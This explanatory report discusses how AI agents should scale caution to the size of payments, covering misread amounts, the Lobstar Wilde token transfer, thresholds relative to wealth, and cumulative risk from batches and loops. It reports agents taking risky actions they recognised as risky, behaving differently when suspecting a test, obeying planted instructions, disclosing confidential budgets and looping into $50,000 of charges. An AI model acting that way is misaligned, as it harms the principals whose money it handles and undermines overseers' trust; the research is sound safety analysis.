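The seriousness of an error can also vary from one question to the next, as it does for an agent's actions. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for errors, based on which mistakes language-model judges considered most serious. A model gains points for answering correctly and for declining questions that have no good answer, and loses points for each error according to its penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, more than any of the other 19 models, but scored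 only 0.73 out of 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 62% right and scored 0.82. GPT-5.6 Sol's greater readiness to answer raised its score where penalties were small but lowered it where they were large.

More reasoning did not reliably help. When Lei and colleagues let four models think before replying, all four answered more of the answerable questions correctly but also answered more of the questions they should have declined. Since declining was the right response to half of the 15,000 questions, a good score depends partly on spotting missing information as well as on weighing consequences.

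Telling an agent that a mistaken payment costs $5,000 is a weak control. A gate outside the model that requires more confidence as the cost rises is more dependable in one respect, because a higher cost can never make the agent act more freely. Moon proves this for a threshold applied to a model's confidence in its answers, but also found that the gate needs calibrated confidence. Settings tuned on one set of questions did poorly on another.

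### Stating a risk and acting on it

An agent's account of how careful it would be may not match what it does, though asking is easier than running it hundreds of times. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. They collected 328 records in which agents had taken risky actions with simulated tools, and built three tests from each. In the first, the model read a general description of the situation, such as an agent deleting files from a user's nearly full disk without checking whether they matter, and said whether the action was risky. In the second, it answered the same question about the actual record. In the third, it took the agent's place just before the risky step and continued from there.

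Models recognised the risk over 98% of the time in the general description and an average of 78% of the time in the actual record. When they had to act, they behaved safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases, depending on the model.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The third test counted only a perfect safety score as a pass, and the researchers chose its situations because agents had already failed in them. The models in these tests date from 2023 to early 2025. AURA-Eval tested newer models with a different method. Its frontier models still assessed the risk explicitly and then acted unsafely in 10% to 17% of the items with no safe way to comply.

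In AURA-Eval's scale items, though, 186 of 237 unsafe actions followed reasoning that did not treat the risk as a concern, and only 50 followed reasoning that did. Together with Tang and colleagues' result, this suggests that agents often know a large action is dangerous but don't use that knowledge unless something prompts them.

Prompting did help in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 18.3% of cases with ordinary instructions and in 55.2% with safety guidelines added. The figure rose to 79.6% when a second copy of the model, given a general description of the situation, reviewed each proposed action and could send it back. Anthropic found something similar in its cybersecurity incidents, where separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised signs that the systems were real, which the model had ignored during the task. A tester could run the bakery's grid with such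 a reviewer to see whether the agent's caution then increases faster as the amount grows, or just increases equally at every amount.

### What could distort the curve

A large amount can make an agent careful for reasons unrelated to the stakes. If the bakery's flour usually costs $840, an invoice for $84,000 is probably a mistake, and the agent should ask about it even if the money would be easy to recover. In the expected-loss rule, a tester who uses that invoice has raised the probability of error along with the loss. To vary only the loss, the tester needs a business that routinely pays every amount on the grid, such as a wholesaler that buys both envelopes and lorries.

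Cedro and colleagues found that most of their models sometimes turned down money offered for no inconvenience at all, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that the offer was suspicious. Some models also tended to reject rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting amounts on either side. A test that uses only round powers of ten could therefore show reversals that have nothing to do with size. Amounts such as $11.80, $118.40 and $1,183 would be safer and take no extra effort to use, although the models in the study have long since been superseded.

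It is harder to keep a model from suspecting that it is being tested. A model that suspects this may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse, as some Claude models did when they treated real systems as simulated ones.

A request to move $10 million looks more like a test than a request to move $10. If an agent's suspicion that it is being tested were the same at every amount, it would change the agent's overall caution but not whether caution rises with the amount. Suppose instead that an agent thinks a $100 payment has a 50% chance of being real and a $10,000 payment has a 0.5% chance. A mistake in a simulation loses no money, so the expected loss is 0.5 × $100 = $50 for the first payment and 0.005 × $10,000 = $50 for the second. An agent that follows the expected-loss rule perfectly would be equally careful about both, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it ignores size.

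The tester can reduce this problem by placing the invoice in the middle of a long batch of routine work, and by reporting separately the runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test. Neither step catches an agent that suspects a test but doesn't write that down. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an article from the UK government's AI Security Institute, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so unwritten suspicion may become harder to detect. Records of real payments avoid the problem because they show how the agent acts with whatever suspicions it has in normal use. But large and small invoices in real records also differ in sender and complexity, so an operator would have to compare invoices from the same supplier, and few suppliers send bills for both $10 and $100,000.

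A curve can also flatten or reverse because the agent misreads the amount, for instance by reading $10,000 as $1,000. After each run, the tester should compare the amount in the agent's payment call or question with the amount on the invoice, and set aside the runs where they differ.

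## Whether agents read the amounts correctly

Suppose an agent is refunding a customer $50. It treats the refund tool's amounts as cents, so it sends 5000, but the tool uses dollars and refunds $5,000. An agent whose caution rises perfectly with the amount would still make this mistake, because it is only as careful as a $50 refund requires.

When an agent misreads an amount, it is often off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, so even rare misreadings can account for most of the expected loss. If an agent sends 2% of its $500 payments to the wrong account and nobody can recover them, the expected loss is 0.02 × $500 = $10 per payment. If it also pays 100 times too much once in every 1,000 payments, that adds 0.001 × $49,500 = $49.50 per payment.

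A gate outside the model can catch the refund if it is set up to treat the tool's amounts as dollars, because it then checks the call as $5,000. It can't help if the agent gives it the wrong figure. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's action until a gate has approved it and recorded the decision. The gate checks the amount that the agent declares, so if a model reads a request for 40,000 as 4,000, the gate checks 4,000. Arslan tested the system on 50 invented loan applications. In a stress test that replaced the model's decisions with automatic approval, the gate refused every loan declared above the lender's limit, 20 in one run and 21 in another. But the system paid some loans whose declared amounts understated the request, four in the first run and three in the second.

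### Where the wrong amount comes from

The calls below show seven common sources of error. All are invented except the last.

| Source of error | What the principal wants | What the agent sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents and dollars | Refund $50 with a tool that counts in dollars | amount: 5000 | Refunds $5,000 |
| Currency without decimals | Pay ¥5,000 | amount: 500000, currency: JPY | Pays ¥500,000 |
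| Token decimals | Send 10 USDC | amount: 1000000000 | Sends 1,000 USDC |
| Comma and point | Pay a German invoice for €12,50 | amount: 1250.00, currency: EUR | Pays €1,250 instead of €12.50 |
| Percent and basis points | Raise a discount by 50 basis points | increase_percent: 50 | Adds 50 percentage points instead of 0.5 |
| Thousands and millions | Set a budget of "250" from a table in thousands of dollars | budget: 250000000 | Sets $250 million instead of $250,000 |
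| Unstated currency | Limit spending to 20,000 Chinese yuan | budget_limit: 20000, in a tool that expects US dollars | Sets $20,000 instead of about $2,857 |

Many payment systems store amounts as a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, such as cents for the dollar. The yen has no smaller unit in use, so an agent that multiplies a yen amount by 100, as it would for dollars, pays a hundred times too much.

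Blockchain tokens vary more, because each has its own number of decimal places. In *INTENT2TX*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to transfer 4.399312393802940721 LPT. LPT has 18 decimal places, so the agent has to send the integer 4399312393802940721. USDC has six, but the agent in the table used eight. If it had used 18, it would have tried to send 10 trillion USDC, and the transfer would have failed because no wallet holds that much. Using eight is more dangerous because the resulting amount is 1,000 USDC, which a wallet may well hold.

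Software that cleans up numbers can introduce errors. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested how well agents look up company figures and used a language model to score the answers. The model was told to remove every comma and keep decimal points. That works for English-style figures, but it would turn the German €1.234,56 into 1.23456, about a thousandth of the true amount.

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so confusing the two changes a rate by a factor of 100. Models also confuse percentages with plain quantities. In a case from *EVM-QuestBench* (2026), the user asked to transfer 15% of a balance of BNB, a cryptocurrency, and the model sent 15 BNB. The transaction ran without an error message. Only weaker models made this mistake.

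Some scale errors are smaller than a factor of 100. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), a small model had to report a company's accounts in units of 10,000 yuan. It gave the working capital as −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16, and the other two figures were also ten times too small. Because all three were wrong by the same factor, comparing them with each other would not have revealed the mistake.

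The yuan example comes from *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), a paper on teaching agents to recover from errors. The agent knew that the tool expected dollars, but it requested the currency conversion and set the limit in the same step, before it had the converted figure. In the next step it noticed the mistake and changed the limit to $2,857.14. It could not have corrected a final payment of $20,000 this way.

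### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes the best-known case of an agent sending the wrong amount, which happened in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde and gave it $50,000 worth of the cryptocurrency SOL to turn into $1 million. He gave it an account on X and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a token named LOBSTAR after the agent and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help.

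One user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $310, for treatment. The agent tried to send roughly that value in LOBSTAR but sent its whole holding of about 52.4 million tokens, worth about $441,000 at the market price. It then posted that it had meant to send a beggar $4. If it meant that literally, it had also confused dollars with SOL.

A decimal error is an obvious possible explanation, though the result would be unlikely to match the wallet's entire balance exactly. If the agent had intended to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point by three digits, it would have sent 52.439 million. At SolanaFloor's valuation, 52,439 tokens were worth about $441, which is close enough to $310 to be plausible.

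According to HODL FM, Pash explained why it did in a retrospective posted on February 23. An earlier session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash stopped the software from saving the agent's recent memory. After the restart, the agent still had its long-term notes but had lost the conversation that covered its wallet balance and where the 52 million tokens came from. It remembered its habit of buying tokens and giving them away. It bought a small amount, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them all.

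In Pash's account, the agent read the number correctly but was wrong about what it represented. It could have calculated how many tokens it had bought by subtracting its balance before the purchase from its balance afterward. Pash's explanation fits the facts better than a decimal error, though it comes from the person responsible for the agent. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* repeats it without adding independent evidence. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request, but the request was clear and the agent's error came later.

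The size of the loss is also less certain than the headlines suggest. DEXTools values the same tokens at about $250,000. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes, reportedly for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. That is about 9% of SolanaFloor's figure, and the agent could hardly have got much more by selling as quickly. The price later rose with the publicity, and at one point the tokens would have been worth almost $550,000. For an expected-loss rule, $40,000 is the better estimate of what was at stake that day, which is still about 130 times what the agent meant to give.

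### How often agents get the amount wrong

Pan and colleagues come closest to measuring whether agents read payment amounts correctly. They took real transactions from Ethereum, a public blockchain, and had a language model write a request that might have led to each one. They then asked 16 models to turn the requests back into transactions, ran the resulting single-step transactions on a copy of the blockchain, and checked whether balances changed by the same amounts as in the originals, within 1%. In a second round, each model first saw three similar requests with the correct transactions.

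| Model | Right effect, no examples | Ran with the wrong effect, no examples | Right effect, three examples | Ran with the wrong effect, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.1% | 7.7% | 69.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 4.1% | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.5% | 7.6% | 70.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 1.3% | 49.2% | 1.3% |

The remaining transactions did not run at all, which usually does less harm than a wrong effect. Llama's low rate of wrong effects is not evidence of skill, since most of its transactions failed outright. In one case, it put a decimal fraction in a field that accepts only whole numbers, which makes the call invalid. Claude Opus 4.5 made a much smaller error when it converted 15,107,747.49 tokens and dropped the 0.49.

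Amount errors account for only some of the wrong effects, which also include wrong tokens and recipients. The benchmark also has a stricter score, on which no model got above 6% on single-step requests without examples or 42% with them. That score doesn't measure amount errors well, because it requires every argument to match the original transaction, including expiry times that the request may not mention. Some of the requests may also be wrong. One specifies a minimum of 153.71 million units of a token, but the minimum in the original transaction is ten times as large if the token has the usual 18 decimal places.

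Benchmarks of financial work classify errors in more detail, but they group unit errors with other kinds. Kim and Huang sorted the mistakes in 4,000 answers from agents with access to a financial database. One category, with 52 errors, includes both misread currencies and confusion of a quarter's figure with the year to date, so misread currencies affected at most 1.3% of the answers. The example questions in the paper specify the unit for the answer, such as "in USD millions", which should make unit errors rarer than in ordinary requests.

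*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on company filings and made "units and scales" a separate error category. It covers misused financial units, ratios mistaken for absolute values and wrong currencies, but not rounding or percentage-point errors, which are counted separately. When questions required several documents, models trained for finance made fewer numerical errors than general open models but were more likely to invent facts.

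The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded. *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had them and three other models answer investment questions by writing database queries. A second expert independently checked 200 of the runs in the main audit.

| Error category | Runs affected, main audit | Runs affected, second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation, including scaling and currency conversion | 83 | 63 |
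| Misread database field, including its units | 22 | 16 |
| Wrong unit or rounding in the displayed answer | 0 | 9 |

The first row includes wrong formulas and the second includes wrong columns, so neither gives a rate for unit errors alone. The third row shows that even experts following the same definitions can disagree about whether an answer has a display error.

An operator could measure its own agent's rate of scale errors by replaying old invoices, but would need a great many. If the agent makes no such errors on 300 invoices, the true rate could still be about 1%. For the $500 payments in the first example, hundredfold overpayments at that rate would cost an average of $495 per payment. Adding a check that catches these errors is therefore safer than relying on a test that found none.

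### Checks that could catch a wrong amount

The simplest remedy is to make the unit part of the amount. A refund tool could require a value of 50.00 and a currency of USD, and reject a bare 5000. *DeFiFlowBench* (2026) tests models that write cryptocurrency workflows. In 53 outputs, the model had set a threshold without a unit, so 0.5 could mean 0.5% or 50%. When the researchers read numbers below one as fractions instead of percentages, 17 outcomes changed and seven of the workflows executed unsafely. The paper recommends explicit units on this evidence, but the comparison does not test how many errors they would prevent.

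Arslan varied whether the prompt stated the unit. The model approved six loans above the lender's limit when the prompt stated the unit and three when it didn't. Approving too large a loan is different from misreading its amount, and the comparison rests on one model and 50 applications, so the result is not a reason to leave units out.

Kim and Huang's results suggest that the tool's description matters too. Of the 46 errors by their best agent, 29 came from asking for the wrong period, largely because the database labelled financial years in its own way, with no explanation. They expect better descriptions to prevent most of these errors, but haven't tested this. An agent would likewise have to guess if a tool's description didn't specify whether an "amount" was in cents.

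Another remedy is to read the value back in words. Before the refund runs, software could display "five thousand US dollars" to the agent or to a person. The software has to produce the words from the call and the tool's definition, because the model would repeat its mistake and write "fifty dollars". Ryt Bank's payment summary is a working read-back, though it doesn't put the amount in words. The bank has not reported how many wrong amounts the summary catches, and none of the benchmarks above tests read-backs.

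Software can also compare the amount with the balance and with past payments. A rule that holds any payment more than ten times the largest earlier one would catch errors by a factor of 100 or 1,000. It would miss the yuan mistake, which was off by a factor of seven. Lowering the limit to three times would catch that mistake but also hold up more genuine payments. Checking the balance helps spot a transfer that would empty the wallet, although what share of the principal's money counts as large is a separate question.

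Pan and colleagues' second round comes closest to testing this remedy. Giving GPT-5.2 three past transactions as examples raised its share of right effects from 54.1% to 69.7%. But the examples also showed the model which contract and function to use, so the improvement may have little to do with amounts. The researchers also didn't use the examples to block anything.

The last remedy is a second, independent conversion. Ordinary software could take the amount from the original invoice, convert it using the currency's official number of decimal places, and block the call if the two results differ. If each conversion is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only one of every 10,000 payments. The check would not catch errors caused by a mislabelled invoice that both conversions rely on.

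Asking a model to check its own work is a weaker check than comparing its figure with one from a separate tool, as the agent could in the yuan example. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that models asked to revise their errors often gave confident corrections that kept the original mistake. Li and Cai found that a small model, before they trained it, later corrected only about 19% of its wrong steps, counting errors of all kinds.

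A trial run can also serve as an independent check. Pan and colleagues used a copy of the blockchain to score transactions, but a wallet could run a transaction on such a copy first to show how much the balance would fall. They did not test this use as a safeguard.

A cap on each transfer would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending all 52.4 million of its tokens. So would a comparison with the agent's earlier gifts, which were worth a few hundred dollars at most. Converting the amount a second time would have given the same result, because the agent did hold 52.4 million tokens and did ask to send them all.

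## Large for whom: fixed amounts or a share of what the principal has

An agent that correctly reads a payment as $1,000 still has to decide whether that is a lot for its principal. A student who loses $1,000 may miss a rent payment, while a large company may never notice. The agent can use a fixed threshold and ask about every payment above, say, $500, whoever owns the money. Or it can use a relative threshold and ask about payments above some share of what the principal has, such as 1%.

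A fixed threshold is simpler than one set as a share of the principal's money. A gate can apply it using only the amount in the call, an auditor can compare it across customers, and nobody has to reveal how much money they have. But $500 is 10% of one person's savings and 0.01% of another's, so no single figure suits both. A relative threshold reflects how much a loss matters to the person who bears it, but someone has to know how much money that person has.

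### The falling value of money

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), the mathematician Bernoulli argued that the value of a sum depends on who receives it. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but the poor man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be sensible to buy it at that price.

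Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds value in inverse proportion to what a person already has. Adding up many small changes gives a logarithm. For someone with wealth W who loses L,

loss in value = ln(W / (W − L))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here is the result for a loss of $1,000:

| Wealth | Share lost | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20% | ln(5,000 / 4,000) = 0.223 |
| $5 million | 0.02% | ln(5,000,000 / 4,999,000) = 0.0002 |

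The loss is about 1,116 times as bad for the poorer person. This is more than the thousandfold difference in their wealth, because each further dollar lost matters more as the savings shrink.

### How the threshold for asking moves

In the earlier example, an agent got 2% of its payments wrong and each question cost $1, so it asked about transfers above $50 that couldn't be undone. Under Bernoulli's rule, it should compare losses by their value to the principal instead of in dollars. How this changes the threshold depends on what a question costs each principal.

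| Cost of a question | Ask above, with $5,000 | Ask above, with $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for both | $50 | $50 |
| $1 for the poorer, $10 for the richer | $50 | $500 |
| An interruption equally unwelcome to both | $50 | About $49,800 |

If a question costs both people $1, wealth has almost no effect on the threshold, because the poorer person feels the cost of the question more, just as they feel a loss more. A company that pays a clerk to answer questions is close to this case, so a fixed threshold suits it fairly well. If the interruption is equally unwelcome to both people, the threshold is about 1% of wealth for each, which is a purely relative standard. Most individuals probably fall somewhere between, since a rich person's time may be worth more than a poor person's, but rarely a thousand times more.

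Wealth matters in all three cases when an action could take a large share of it. For someone with $5,000, losing $4,000 is about seven times as bad as losing $1,000. The formula gives no finite value for losing everything, and Bernoulli wrote that a man who takes such a risk "acts like a simpleton". An agent that followed the formula would therefore ask before risking the principal's whole wealth, however unlikely a mistake was.

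Bernoulli's example of a merchant buying insurance resembles the agent's choice, because asking a question, like buying insurance, means accepting a sure loss to protect against a possible one. The merchant is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in 100 sink, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500 rubles, so a merchant who simply counted rubles would never buy it. Under Bernoulli's rule, he should insure if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles. If the price falls to 600 rubles, he should insure if his other wealth is below 20,478 rubles.

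A bank balance is a poor measure of wealth in this sense. Bernoulli counted earning power as wealth, noting that a beggar who collects ten ducats a year would hardly accept 50 to stop begging for good. A newly qualified doctor with $5,000 can therefore absorb a loss better than someone with the same balance and no prospect of work.

Bernoulli also described a rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom, and who values that sum more than a poorer man would. He thought such exceptions were very rare, but bills with deadlines often create similar situations. If someone has $900 and owes $850 in rent tomorrow, a mistaken $100 payment does more harm than the formula indicates.

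### Precedents in accounting and company law

Accountants already judge errors partly by their size relative to the business. They call an error material if a reasonable person would probably consider it important. Many companies and auditors have treated errors below 5% of a reported figure as immaterial. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this rule of thumb as a first step but rejects relying on it alone. A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, affects whether the company meets the terms of a loan, or hides an unlawful transaction.

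An agent should not let a payment through only because it is a small share of the principal's money. Suppose a bakery has $100,000 and its agent is about to make a doubtful payment of $1,500. That is only 1.5% of the bakery's money, but it could take the balance below the minimum that the bakery's loan requires.

Companies also scale authority by rank, for example by letting a manager approve small purchases and sending larger ones to a director. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, directors themselves need the approval of the company's members, usually its shareholders, before they buy a substantial non-cash asset from the company or sell one to it. An asset is substantial if it is worth more than £100,000, or if it is worth more than £5,000 and more than 10% of the company's net assets.

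| Company's net assets | 10% of net assets | Approval needed above |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £3,000 | £5,000 |
| £400,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| £10 million | £1 million | £100,000 |

The rule exists partly because directors have a conflict of interest in such deals, so its figures may be too strict for everyday spending. Its structure is still useful for agents. It combines a relative threshold with a fixed one, and it uses the net assets figure from the last annual accounts, so nobody has to investigate the company's finances before each deal.

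### When somebody else bears the loss

A relative threshold makes sense only if it is based on the wealth of whoever would bear the loss. Suppose a company with $50 million has a payroll agent that underpays a cleaner by $600. That is about 0.001% of the company's money but 40% of the cleaner's if she has $1,500. Her loss in value is 0.51 by Bernoulli's formula, more than twice that of the person who lost $1,000 out of $5,000. The agent will rarely know the cleaner's savings, so a fixed threshold is safer for payments to individuals, however rich the payer is.

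A limit on the number of people affected should also be the same for operators of any size. If an agent leaks the health records of 1,000 patients, they may be all of a small clinic's patients or 0.01% of a hospital chain's, but the leak is equally bad for each patient. The limit could be lower when the people are more vulnerable, a factor that Shang and colleagues vary separately from scale in their tests. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) makes the related point that advice can be safe for one user and harmful to another in different circumstances.

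### What it costs to tell an agent your means

An agent can't apply a relative threshold without knowing roughly what the principal can afford, and it may reveal that information to others. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an agent shop for headphones by talking to a seller's agent. The buyer's agent had a description of the customer's life but no budget in half of the 720 conversations, and a confidential budget but no description in the other half. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

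When the customer's true limit rose by $100, the estimate rose by about $100 if the agent had the description, but only $21 if it had the budget. Removing references to the customer's job and lifestyle from the conversations barely helped, because the agent's questions and choices still reflected the kind of customer it was shopping for. A seller could use such an estimate to charge more.

An agent can also reveal its budget. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), many buyer agents readily told the seller their budget, despite an instruction not to unless strictly necessary. Agents with high budgets often paid more than the retail price. The principal can avoid both problems by choosing a threshold, such as "ask me above $50", and having a gate enforce it, so that the model doesn't need to know the balance or the threshold.

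*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested had its own default attitude to risk when the instructions did not settle the trade-off. If instructions don't say whether "large" means a fixed amount or a share of what the principal has, two customers with the same needs could get different levels of caution because their agents run on different models.

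### Whether models adjust to the principal's wealth

Models respond to wealth, but not always in ways that protect the principal. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 agents identical requests from invented users with different finances. The agents could look up a user's profile or read their email, and then recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list. Eight agents consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap for flights, averaging $198.

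Some wealthy travellers may want a more comfortable seat, so recommending a more expensive flight to them isn't always a mistake. But models still recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users than to poorer ones when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, while the gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were about $20. A numerical price limit nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

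An operator who shares a customer's balance so that the agent takes more care with a poor customer's money might find that the agent also spends a rich customer's money more freely. Withholding only the financial details largely removed the gap in flight prices, while withholding other details, such as the user's job, usually did not.

Wealth has much less influence on investment advice. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four GPT models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000. When they fitted simple statistical models to the advice, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 54% to 88% of the weight in predicting how much to put in shares, and income carried little. Ross and Lo distinguish willingness to take risks from capacity to bear losses, and find that the GPT models' advice depends almost entirely on willingness. An agent that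 advised the same way might treat "I don't mind risk" as permission to invest someone's last $5,000 in shares.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that GPT-5.2 recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even to simulated people with enough accessible savings to avoid them. Its advice improved when the prompt described the person's finances in detail and referred to planning over a lifetime, so how an operator presents the principal's means may matter.

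Other experiments gave the model money of its own or had it play a rich or poor person. In *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024), models invested roughly the same share of their starting sum as that sum grew up to 50-fold, as Bernoulli's rule would recommend. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) found in *Investor risk profiles of large language models* that three older models gave more risk-tolerant answers when they played a wealthier investor.

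*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a gambling game. When GPT-4.1 played a poor person with $50, it staked an average of 13.5% of its starting money per round, compared with 4.5% when it played a middle-income person with $500. But the prompt told the poor player to take calculated risks and the middle-income player to manage risk, so the difference may have little to do with wealth. Playing a poor person is also a different task from managing a poor person's money.

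None of these experiments recorded whether an agent asks before acting, and no published test appears to have measured that while varying the principal's wealth. Some models are more careful when choosing for a person than for themselves, but that doesn't show whether they are more careful for a poor person than for a rich one.

A tester could fill the gap by extending the bakery's grid of invoices. The agent would handle each amount several times for principals with $5,000, $50,000, $500,000 and $5 million, leaving out payments that the account could not cover. The tester could then fit

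ln(odds of asking) = a + b × ln(amount) − d × ln(balance)

where the odds are the chance that the agent asks divided by the chance that it doesn't. If b is positive and d is zero, the agent responds only to the amount. If d equals b, it responds only to the share of the balance. A value in between would mean that it gives some weight to both.

Every account should have a history of similar payments, so that a payment doesn't look like a mistake just because the balance is small. A second version could hold the company's wealth constant and vary the recipient's, to test whether the agent notices when an underpayment would hurt someone else.

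### Asking when either threshold is crossed

An operator can combine the two standards by having the agent ask when the possible loss exceeds either a fixed amount or a share of the principal's means. The lower of the two then decides. With a fixed threshold of $1,000 and a relative one of 1%, the results are:

| Principal's means | 1% of means | Ask above |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 | $50 |
| $50,000 | $500 | $500 |
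| $5 million | $50,000 | $1,000 |

This rule protects poorer principals without letting the threshold rise without limit for richer ones. It also limits the damage when the software has the wrong figure for the principal's means. If it reads $50,000 as $5 million, a purely relative threshold would rise from $500 to $50,000, and the agent could empty the account without asking. Under the combined rule, the threshold would rise only to $1,000. If the software underestimates the principal's means, at worst the agent asks some unnecessary questions.

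The drawback is that the agent asks whenever either standard requires it, which is at least as often as under one alone. A company that pays many routine $2,000 invoices would need a fixed threshold above $1,000, at least for established suppliers.

At the other extreme, someone with $200 would have to approve every purchase above $2. The operator could add a minimum, like the £5,000 in the UK rule, and ignore the relative threshold below it. But small losses can hurt most when people have very little, so the agent should still ask before making a payment that would leave too little for the next bill.

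If the operator doesn't know the principal's means, it can start with a fixed threshold low enough for the poorest customers it expects, and let each customer choose a different one.

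## When many small actions add up to a large one

A threshold for a single payment, whether fixed or relative, does not account for how many payments the agent makes. If a shop's agent has to ask only about refunds above $50, it can issue 400 refunds of $49, totaling $19,600, without asking anyone.

The refunds also pass the expected-loss rule. With a 2% error rate and no way to get the money back, each refund has an expected loss of 0.02 × $49 = $0.98, just under the $1 that a question costs in the earlier examples. How much the shop should worry about its cumulative exposure, the total amount at stake across all 400 refunds, depends on what could make them wrong.

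### Scattered errors and shared ones

The errors may be unrelated. For example, a clerk may have mistyped one order number, and another customer's missing parcel may have turned up. Or the agent may have misunderstood the whole job. If the owner wanted a list of customers who might be due a refund, and the agent took this as an instruction to pay them, all 400 refunds are wrong.

If each of n refunds is wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, then

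chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a single misunderstanding is the only thing that can go wrong, the chance of an error stays at p no matter how large the batch is. The average loss is the same whether errors are related or independent, because expected losses add up in both cases.

| 400 refunds of $49, each 2% likely to be wrong | Independent errors | One shared misunderstanding |
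|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong refunds | 8 | 8 |
| Average loss | $392 | $392 |
| Chance of at least one wrong refund | 99.97% | 2% |
| Loss that 99% of batches stay within | $735 | $19,600 |
| Chance of losing the full $19,600 | Practically zero | 2% |

If the errors are independent, the shop will almost certainly lose a few hundred dollars, which it can treat as a running cost. Asking about every refund would cost $400 and prevent at most $392 in losses. If a single misunderstanding would affect every refund, the agent should treat the batch as one action with a 2% chance of losing $19,600. One question prevents an average loss of $392 if the owner spots the mistake, so it would be worth asking even if reading a summary of the batch took $5 worth of attention.

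Most batches carry both risks. The shared kind deserves more suspicion when one instruction, one script or one price list determined every item.

Recorded runs offer some evidence of how often a shared cause leads to the same action many times. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) examined 35 hostile instructions planted in the AgentDojo benchmark, each encountered by at least 20 runs working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the runs that encountered an instruction took the same external action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. Repeated attempts at the same customer-service task in τ-bench also tended to take the same actions, but this is weaker evidence because agents that all act correctly will also match. Neither result measures how often an honest misunderstanding would lead many runs to take the same action.

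### Loops and repeated payments

An agent stuck in a loop can take thousands of small actions that nobody planned. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial-services company used an agent to reconcile discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the billing databases.

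Each call cost a little over $3, so a $50 limit per call would have allowed all of them. A $500 limit on the total would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, in well under a minute. Churchill, whose firm runs agents unattended, also concludes that the total needs a limit. The total has to be checked before each call, because a spending alert may arrive after the money is gone.

The agent's error probability also changes during a loop. An operator may know from its logs that 2% of a tool's calls fail, but when the same call has just failed ten times for the same reason, the next attempt will very probably fail too. An agent that updated its estimate would stop after a few failures, even if each attempt cost only $3.

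A total limit can also fail because of how someone sets it up. A balance that refills automatically can look like a budget, but it doesn't limit total spending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes a weekend's spending at the billing company Maxio on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. According to Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, the chief executive had set the agent's wallet to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out.

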